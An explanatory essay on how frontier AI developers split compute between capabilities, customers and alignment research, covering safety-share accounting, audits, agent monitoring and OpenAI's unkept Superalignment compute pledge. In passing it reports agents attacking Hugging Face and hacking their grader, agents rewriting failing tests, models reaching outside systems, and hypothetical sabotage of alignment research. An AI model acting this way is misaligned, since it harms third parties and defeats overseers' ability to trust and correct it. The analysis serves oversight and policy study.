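# Would frontier AI developers spend the window on alignment under competitive pressure?

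## Why does using AI for alignment research depend on how developers divide their compute?

Alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It falls mainly to frontier developers, which are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and state projects that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Their newest models work as agents. Given a goal, an agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and carries on, sometimes for hours, with little supervision. It can be very good at a task and still do it in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents struck targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader"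 that scored their performance. Alignment researchers try to find out why models do such things and how to train them not to. One open problem is how a person or a weaker model can supervise a model that understands the task better than the supervisor does.

People have done most alignment research so far, but frontier developers now plan to hand much of it to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In the same post, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

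### The window

The plan assumes a window, a period in which AI is useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. Extra effort before the window opens achieves little. Amodei thinks proposals to slow AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Models have also become far better research assistants. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models managed this roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for original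 research but falls well short of it.

The window closes when agents can do catastrophic harm, or when people can no longer tell whether the agents' research is sound. In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop about AI systems that do AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect such research to produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time to review them. Several participants raised a worse possibility, that systems with unwanted goals could turn the research process toward those goals. This would especially damage alignment research, because the suspect systems would be doing the work meant to correct them. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 a swarm as misaligned as July's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's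 infrastructure.

How long the window lasts depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, with little or no human work. Some of the workshop's participants expected each improvement to speed up the next, which would leave a short window. Others expected the steps that remain slow to limit how much faster the whole process can get, a pattern known as Amdahl's law. Humans would then stay closely involved, and the window could last for years. Toner and colleagues doubt that data can settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes him as believing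 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### How much research agents already do

Both companies have published self-reported figures on the amount of AI labor in their research, but the figures measure different things.

As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI measures agents' total running time in standard eight-hour days, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the human total. The human total covers the whole research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the agent total misses some usage. Running time is also a poor guide to output. Over the preceding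 six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic followed with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. This figure counts agents at a single moment, while OpenAI's ratio compares a total of hours with staff time, so converting one into the other would require more data. If 30,000 agents were running day and night, they would supply the equivalent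 of 90,000 eight-hour workdays every 24 hours.

Anthropic also reported that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The term refers to a level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes AL4, the "leads" level, as a person giving a broad instruction and then only supervising while the AI does nearly all of the task. Work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic built the measure from internal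 work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risks. The 26% is also only a share of work, and a task that Claude leads may matter a great deal to progress or hardly at all.

Later in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic with deep access to the company. The blogger thezvi relays its main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and research done by AI probably accounted for most of the gain. The developers that own this AI labor decide whether it goes to alignment.

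### Why copyable labor stays scarce

A developer can start another copy of a trained model in moments, but AI research labor, the research work that agents do, is not close to free because each copy needs compute. Developers also use this computing capacity to train models, run experiments and serve customers. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and a person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are not OpenAI's own costs, but OpenAI might earn about as much by selling the same capacity to customers.

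An AI agent doing alignment research needs compute for its experiments as well as for running the agent itself. Suppose an agent proposes a training method that should make models more honest. To find out whether it works, the agent has to train one model with the method and one without, then test both. Adding ten more agents produces more proposals, but each proposal needs its own runs. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish, and Toner and colleagues list it among the factors that could hold back automated research.

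Compute is scarce in the sense that matters here if every chip has another valuable use, even if progress doesn't stall, and there is good evidence that every chip does. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to higher-security environments. Within a week, the processors allotted to Astra-class models in one large category of training work fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's interpretation is that researchers found other uses for the capacity freed by the new rules. This kind of scarcity is compatible with METR's findings. According to thezvi, the investigators saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how much it dealt with compute.

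A developer could escape the problem to some extent by buying more chips. According to a May 2026 headline under Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, frontier labs don't use most AI compute "yet". A developer with enough money can therefore outbid other buyers. But five days later, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The developer would also still have to decide what the new chips will run.

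### One hundred units

Capabilities research, safety work and serving paying customers compete for a developer's compute. Capabilities research makes models more capable, whatever its effect on safety. Safety work includes alignment research, monitoring, security, evaluation and safeguards against misuse. A developer with 100 units of compute might use 50 to serve customers, 45 for capabilities research and 5 for safety work. This split is invented but not wildly unrealistic, since Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its AI research compute for one week in July 2026. To double its safety work, the developer could take 5 units from either of the other uses.

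| | Starting split | 5 units from capabilities research | 5 units from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Capabilities research | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Safety work | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety share of all compute | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety share of research compute | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Taking the units from capabilities research removes a ninth of its compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the developer would need 13.5 months to make 12 months' progress. The true delay may well be shorter, because research progress is seldom proportional to its inputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. Redwood reads Anthropic as having claimed around forty times. If progress grows as a power of labor, Redwood's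 guess implies an exponent of about 0.43, and losing a ninth would stretch 12 months to about 12.6. That is probably too low for this case, since a cut in compute removes experiments as well as labor. A delay of roughly three to six weeks a year is a fair estimate for the example. The delay would grow if better models make better researchers, because the developer would then also start the next year with weaker agents, including those that do alignment research.

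If the developer takes the units from customers, it can serve a tenth less and loses revenue, because while demand outruns supply it could have sold all of that capacity. Its research pace stays the same this year but might fall next year, because revenue pays for chips. If next year's compute scales with this year's revenue, a developer that would have had 200 units has 180. Keeping 10% for safety work then gives safety 18 units, compared with 10 if the developer had never moved any compute. Capabilities research, at 45% of the smaller total, gets 81 units instead of 90. Some of the customers the developer turned away will also have gone to a rival, and their payments will help buy the rival's chips.

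The example also applies to pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that once research passes a danger threshold, governments push companies to move resources out of the riskiest research and into either making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. A developer could comply by moving 5 units of compute from capabilities research to serving customers. Progress would slow and revenue would rise, but safety work would still have 5 units.

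### The safety tax

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. In the example, it comes to some weeks of delay a year or a tenth of the revenue, depending on who gives up the units. Developers may recover part of it, since customers prefer models that do what they ask. Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Amodei still hopes for one, but by September 2026 he had concluded that investing in safety was not enough without also slowing capabilities.

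For a developer with no competitors, the tax only delays progress. A developer with a three-month lead over its nearest rival that bears the tax at the proportional rate gives up about 1.3 months of progress each year. If the rival bears no tax, the lead is gone in a little over two years. If the rival bears the same tax, the lead doesn't shrink. This is why Amodei wants developers to slow down together, which in his view would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Toner and colleagues expect that competitive pressure will drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences.

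Whether developers would "spend the window on alignment" is too loose a question to answer. It doesn't specify what total the share is measured against. The same 10 units could be 10% of a developer's total compute or 20% of its research compute, and the share of staff could differ from both. It also doesn't specify a duration. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But 20% of research compute for one year provides about as many agent-hours and experiments as 10% for two years, and on the slower schedule later, stronger models do more of the work. The answer will also depend on what rivals do. A more precise question is what fraction of its research compute a frontier developer would give to alignment research, and for how many months of the window, while its closest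 competitor gave less.

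## What counts as safety work, and how much of it do developers do?

A developer's safety share depends on which work is counted as safety and which total it is divided by. The developer usually makes both choices for published figures. Either choice can double or halve the share without any change in what the researchers do.

### Which work belongs in the count

Seven kinds of work are commonly called "safety". Most of them also improve the product or protect the business, so a developer could easily relabel ordinary work as safety.

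| Kind of work | What the developer gains anyway | How ordinary work could pass as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More reliable models, where customers notice the problem | Counting any research on accuracy |
| Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model | Some help with finding faults | Counting tools that engineers use to raise performance |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Fewer accidents, and agents that can run unattended | Counting routine logging and quality control |
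| Security | Protection for trade secrets and customer data | Counting the ordinary IT department |
| Misuse filters | Fewer scandals and lawsuits, at the price of some annoyed customers | Counting spam and fraud control |
| Dangerous-capability tests | A measure of progress, and tasks to train on | Counting general benchmarking |
| Training models to obey users | A product that people can use | Calling all of it alignment |

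Training models to obey users is the hardest of these to classify. Typically, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those that score well. This is alignment in the literal sense, because the model ends up doing more of what people want. It also turns a raw language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that people will pay for, so a developer with no interest in safety would do it too.

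For the other kinds of safety work, it also helps to ask what a developer motivated only by profit would fund, because competition doesn't lead developers to cut that work. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that its own program seems to pass, customers notice and complain, and the developer fixes the problem to keep them. But if an agent does slightly worse work whenever its task is to study flaws in AI models, no customer would see it. Research on catching that kind of sabotage earns nothing, though it matters a great deal to a plan that hands alignment research to agents. A developer could therefore report a large and stable safety share made up mostly of work that the market already rewards.

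Dangerous-capability tests can serve both safety and capabilities work. They measure whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks. To run one, testers build a realistic task and a program that scores the result automatically. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards, needs the same two things. Developers can therefore later use a safety team's hacking test to train a model to hack better, and the compute used to build the test would still count as safety compute.

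Any company with millions of customers uses security and misuse filters to guard its data and block abuse. A frontier developer may go further, protecting its models against theft by foreign states or blocking help with biological weapons. Only this extra effort belongs to the safety tax, but a budget line for "security" won't separate it from the ordinary work.

The share of compute a developer reports as safety research can depend heavily on how it counts work that also improves capabilities. Suppose a developer uses 3% of its research compute on safety research with no effect on capabilities, 5% on research that mainly serves safety but also improves the models somewhat, 8% on research that serves both equally, and the remaining 84% on capabilities. If it counts everything with a safety purpose, it reports 16%. For its own estimate, according to Soni, Anthropic counted compute that served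 both equally as capabilities, which would give 8% here if mainly-safety work still counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking whether developers have really slowed down, counts compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, which would give 3%.

### One team, four percentages

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Another invented developer has 1,000 researchers, 150 of whom work on safety. It has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research and 50 for customers. The safety researchers get three units. The company publishes 50 pieces of research a year, 30 of them about safety. The same 150 people therefore account for 15% of its research staff, 6% of its research compute, 3% of all its compute and 60% of its published research.

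The staff and compute figures differ because each of the 850 other researchers uses nearly three times as much compute as a safety researcher. A developer that wanted to look better could hire 50 more safety researchers without giving them any more chips, which would raise the staff share to 19% and leave the compute share unchanged. If compute for the customer business doubled instead, safety would fall from 3% to 2% of all compute, even though the safety team had lost no staff or chips.

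Safety work's share of research compute can also rise without any increase in safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented disclosure for a developer that isn't slowing down. Of all its compute, 64% goes to capabilities research and 4% to research with minimal effect on capabilities, so the latter is about 6% of research compute. In their example of a developer that does slow down, capabilities research takes 20% of compute and customers 51%. If the 4% stayed the same, it would be about 17% of research compute, nearly triple the earlier share, with no added compute for safety work.

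The share of staff working on safety also becomes less informative as agents take over the work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so people supplied about a quarter of the combined working time. A company could put 30% of its staff on safety while nearly all of its agents worked on capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, which in this field is largely compute. It argues that existing data consists mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

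Research compute is the most useful total for measuring the share of effort that goes to safety during the window. Agents and their experiments both use it, and growth in the customer business doesn't distort it. The share still needs an absolute figure alongside it, such as chip-hours spent on safety, because the share can rise when total research compute shrinks, even if safety work doesn't grow.

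### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week, July 13 to July 20, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what the company counted. Alignment research alone therefore used less than 6%, unless the other two used no compute.

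Safety took about 12% of the compute in research that AI agents led. This figure is more relevant to the window, when agents would do most of the research. It looks encouraging because it suggests that Anthropic directs its agents toward safety at twice the overall rate of 6%. The agents can have directed at most about half of the compute, since 12% of any larger part would come to more than 6% of the whole. If they directed a quarter, safety's share of the other three quarters was 4%.

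The gap may reflect which projects agents lead rather than a preference for safety. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. If people still direct the largest training runs, those runs fall outside the agent-led work and lower the safety share of the rest. The agents' 12% would then be higher only because their total excludes the most compute-intensive capabilities work.

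Anthropic calls both estimates conservative because of its rule on mixed work. Business Today also reports the company's point that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. That was a good reason to distrust a compute share when people did the thinking, but it gets weaker as agents take over, because their thinking uses compute and is counted in the total.

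A single week is a short sample. The safety share would be lower in a week of heavy frontier training than in a week of small experiments, and a one-week figure doesn't show which kind of week it covers. The week also came before Anthropic disclosed, on July 30, that its models had reached outside systems during security tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security by the end of August. Such a move changes the staff share immediately but might barely affect research compute.

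Anthropic chose the week, the categories and the rule, and did the counting itself, so the 6% is a self-report. Still, a developer trying to impress could more easily have reported safety's share of staff or publications. Anthropic also says it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. The 6% is therefore the share spent by a developer known for its concern with safety while it was competing without such coordination.

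### Counting publications

Outsiders can see what companies publish, though not their compute logs. In January 2026, for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from a publications index that starts in 2023. He gave each title to Google's Gemini model, which estimated the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each result to safety or not safety and fitted a trend over time for each company.

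Anthropic's share of safety publications fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it equal to OpenAI. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its coding tool, began to publish more.

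He described the method as accurately measuring a variable with a dubious connection to the one of interest. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so a few titles can change its trend. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The method counts a blog post the same as a paper, regardless of how many people wrote either. Titles also give the model little information for classifying work that serves both safety and capabilities.

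Readers of Finke's cross-posted version found larger problems. One pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it publishes much of its safety work. This would make Anthropic's safety share look too low and could account for part of its decline. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides its effort on those models. The same reader doubted that any public data could answer the question, because developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that most are never published, while commercially useful safety work is.

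That last objection is hard to fix. Adding the missing blog would take an afternoon, and Finke planned to do it. But if a developer keeps most of its capabilities research secret, its publications will show a high safety share however it spends its compute, and the share will rise further as competition makes it more secretive. Publication counts can show what a company wants to talk about, but they can't rank developers by effort. Finke's count also leaves out companies without a tidy public list of their research, among them Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

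### Is OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost safety spending?

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

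It also doesn't mean that 20% of OpenAI's compute now goes to safety. If the covered work uses 30 units out of 100, monitoring uses another six. Even if the system covered all the company's work, monitoring would use 20 units out of 120, or about 17%. The real share depends on how much work counts as riskiest.

By the definition used here, this monitoring is safety work, and OpenAI spends its own resources on it. But unlike a research budget, it grows in step with the work being monitored. Suppose the company doubles its riskiest research from 30 units to 60. Monitoring doubles from six units to twelve, and the company can report that it has doubled its spending on safety, even though its alignment research hasn't changed. A safety share that includes monitoring can even rise because a developer is moving faster into dangerous research, as more of its work comes under the rule.

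Whether monitoring helps to align later models depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking an action prevents immediate harm but doesn't change the model. It also gives researchers an example of bad behavior to study. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and its online monitor, which checks actions before they happen, blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system that reviews agents' records afterwards flagged one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

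Fifty cases a week are useful if alignment researchers receive them and have the compute to reproduce the behavior and test explanations for it. Without that compute, the cases are only a record of incidents. A developer could also use them badly, by training the model on flagged cases until the alarms stop. It would then be hard to tell whether the model had stopped misbehaving or had learned which behavior sets off the alarm.

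Monitoring contributes to alignment indirectly. A developer that wants agents to do alignment research before it fully trusts them needs some way to catch sabotage, and monitoring is the obvious one. Developers may therefore be unable to use the window without it, which is a good reason to fund it. It is also worth reporting separately from alignment research, because a developer can have excellent monitoring and do almost no research into making the next model better behaved.

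### What an auditor would need

In its September post, Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are easier to count than ideas, but measuring the share of compute used for safety requires knowing what each chip was doing, and a processor training a more honest model looks much like one training a more capable model.

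Dean and Larsen describe how a developer could make its use of compute checkable. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the number of hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets, which agent started the job, and which other jobs and agents it started. For monitoring jobs, the log would identify the jobs being monitored. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit and label each job as capabilities or not, using a mix of AI and human judgment. It would also estimate how much capacity sat idle, because it could otherwise report unexplained hours as idle time.

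Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its split of compute between capabilities and non-capabilities work, with its method and an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify it. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that a company couldn't hide one huge mislabeled job among a hundred small, correctly labeled ones. If a tenth of the compute labeled non-capabilities is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would miss it entirely about 4% of the time, and if a twentieth is, about 21% of the time. Both numbers assume that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which is harder than getting one into the sample.

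Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities activities that still works when companies reword their projects to avoid it, and that experts can apply without endless argument. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet both needs. But they make exceptions because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to the models spreads power and knowledge more widely. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work, and they treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development if these prove too hard to judge.

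A rule this strict would limit some valuable alignment research. Finding training methods that make a model follow its developer's intentions on difficult tasks, for example, will probably also make the model more useful. Under a cap on capabilities compute, that research would compete with ordinary capabilities work, while interpretability and other research with few side effects would not. A looser rule would protect alignment research that also improves capabilities, but it would let developers exempt ordinary capabilities projects by describing them in the same words. I don't think any wording removes the problem, though a reviewer with access to the code could judge many cases that a definition can't settle.

 

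Audits are also limited by their accuracy. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown once companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research has dropped from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the 6% refers to all compute, the audit couldn't distinguish a developer that had doubled its safety research from one that had abandoned it, because safety research takes only 4% of compute in their example. Checking the safety share would require closer inspection of the safety jobs, which is feasible because they are a small part of the total.

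Dean and Larsen worry about two kinds of evasion that don't require anyone to lie outright. A company could rent compute elsewhere and leave it out of the total, or its staff could gradually stretch the meaning of "non-capabilities". They want the company to state explicitly that it does neither, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that developers must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. One reason to make that move sooner comes from thezvi, who notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its own scaling policy alongside it. What a company files under the law may therefore differ from the policy it follows.

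### How much evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could in principle read the job logs. Anthropic said in September that it would bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access to internal processes, systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. Their tasks would include tracking measures such as the compute split. OpenAI made a similar commitment.

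By early December, thezvi judged that the developers were giving evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they had promised. He attributes the shortfall to intellectual property concerns, which make such access expensive and awkward even for a well-meaning company. He is a commentator, not an evaluator, so his account is secondhand.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers firmer evidence on a related limit, how much evaluators may publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether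 its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

This arrangement might work better for the safety share than it did for the speed of research. METR was trying to explain why progress had accelerated, and that explanation was itself commercially valuable to a rival. A rival would learn very little from a statement that safety took between 5% and 7% of research compute over three months, so a developer would have a weak case for redacting it. But to confirm the figure, an evaluator has to open individual jobs and read the code and datasets, which are what a developer most wants to protect. An evaluator who receives only the totals can check that they add up to 100%, but can't tell whether the jobs counted as safety work belong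 in that category.

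## Did OpenAI keep its promise of 20% of its compute, and have other promises held?

OpenAI promised a specific amount of compute to alignment research, but no outsider could check whether it delivered. On July 5, 2023, it announced a Superalignment team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and said that over those four years it would give the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

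The team's plan was an early version of the one frontier developers now follow. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more powerful systems. People won't be able to rate the answers of systems much smarter than they are, so the team planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models trained on tasks that people can check behave on tasks that people can't. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the models. Finally, it would test its methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

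### What a fifth of the compute "secured to date" amounts to

The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so chips that OpenAI acquired after July 2023 did not add to it. Readers could easily miss this. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* described the team as having 20% of OpenAI's compute. Leike himself said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

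Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total then tripled every year. The growth rate is invented, but any fast growth has the same effect.

| July | Total compute | Pledged 20 units as a share | 20% of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 540 |

After three years the pledge is worth less than 1% of capacity. If compute only doubled each year, it would be worth 2.5%.

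The table also uses the most generous reading, in which the 20 units run continuously for all four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team would have had 5 units in July 2026, or about 0.2% of capacity. If OpenAI left most of the total to the last year, alignment would get about 15 units that year, still well under 1%.

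OpenAI didn't specify which teams would receive the compute either. It pledged the 20% to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count relevant work outside the Superalignment team toward the pledge. It could not reasonably count work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, because the announcement described the new team's work as additional to that.

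A fixed amount has some merit, because a company can't know how much compute it will have in four years, and a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have been a large budget for a team of a few dozen people. But as a company's compute grows, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of it, just when AI systems become good enough to do alignment research. The Superalignment plan needed little compute until the automated researcher existed and a great deal afterwards. In the example, OpenAI would have reached September 2026, when it announced its "research intern", with a pledge equal to less than 1% of its compute.

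### Refused requests and resignations

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the Superalignment team received far less than 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

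In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, though he formally remained at the company until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse afterward, and that Sutskever had been its only member with enough standing at the company to win arguments over chips.

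Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the preceding months. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which still had about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

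### How good is the evidence?

The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. According to a summary by Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

| Account | Claim about compute | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune's sources, May 2024 | Never close to 20%, with extra requests routinely refused | Anonymous, and no figure for what the team did get |
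| Jan Leike, May 2024 | The team was sometimes short of compute | On the record, but no figure and no mention of the 20% in the published extracts |
| New Yorker, April 2026, as reported by Tech Brew | About 1–2%, on the oldest hardware | Doesn't make clear what total the percentage refers to |
| OpenAI | No figure; it did not respond to Fortune's questions | Holds the records that could settle the matter |

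Fortune's sources had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he would have it changed. People who left in anger may exaggerate, but these sources agreed with each other and with the one senior person who spoke openly. The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same people, so its report isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

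Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They argued more for testing models under development than for theoretical work on future ones. Two years later, Altman gave a general explanation for his changing commitments, which The Decoder reported from the New Yorker. He said that the field moves extremely fast and that some people want a leader who never changes his mind. Neither reply gave a figure for the team's compute.

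In the example, OpenAI would have had about 250 units of compute ten months after the announcement, so the 1–2% would be 2.5 to 5 units. That is at most a quarter of the 20 units in the generous reading. It could just satisfy a promise of 5% a year, and it fits the version in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. That year runs from July 2026 to July 2027, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI still has time. Neither Kahn nor Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has made this argument, and the company disbanded the team it had called its main research bet on the problem. OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it in 2023, but it is harder to say whether it broke the exact words because they left so much open.

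### What became of the team's work?

OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that the company said it did not want to keep them cloistered. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training the newest model do learn about its problems sooner and have a better chance of changing how it is trained. But a separate team has a budget that someone can compare with a promise. Once the researchers were spread across the organization, it was no longer obvious who should receive the 20%, and managers could more easily move them onto work with product deadlines.

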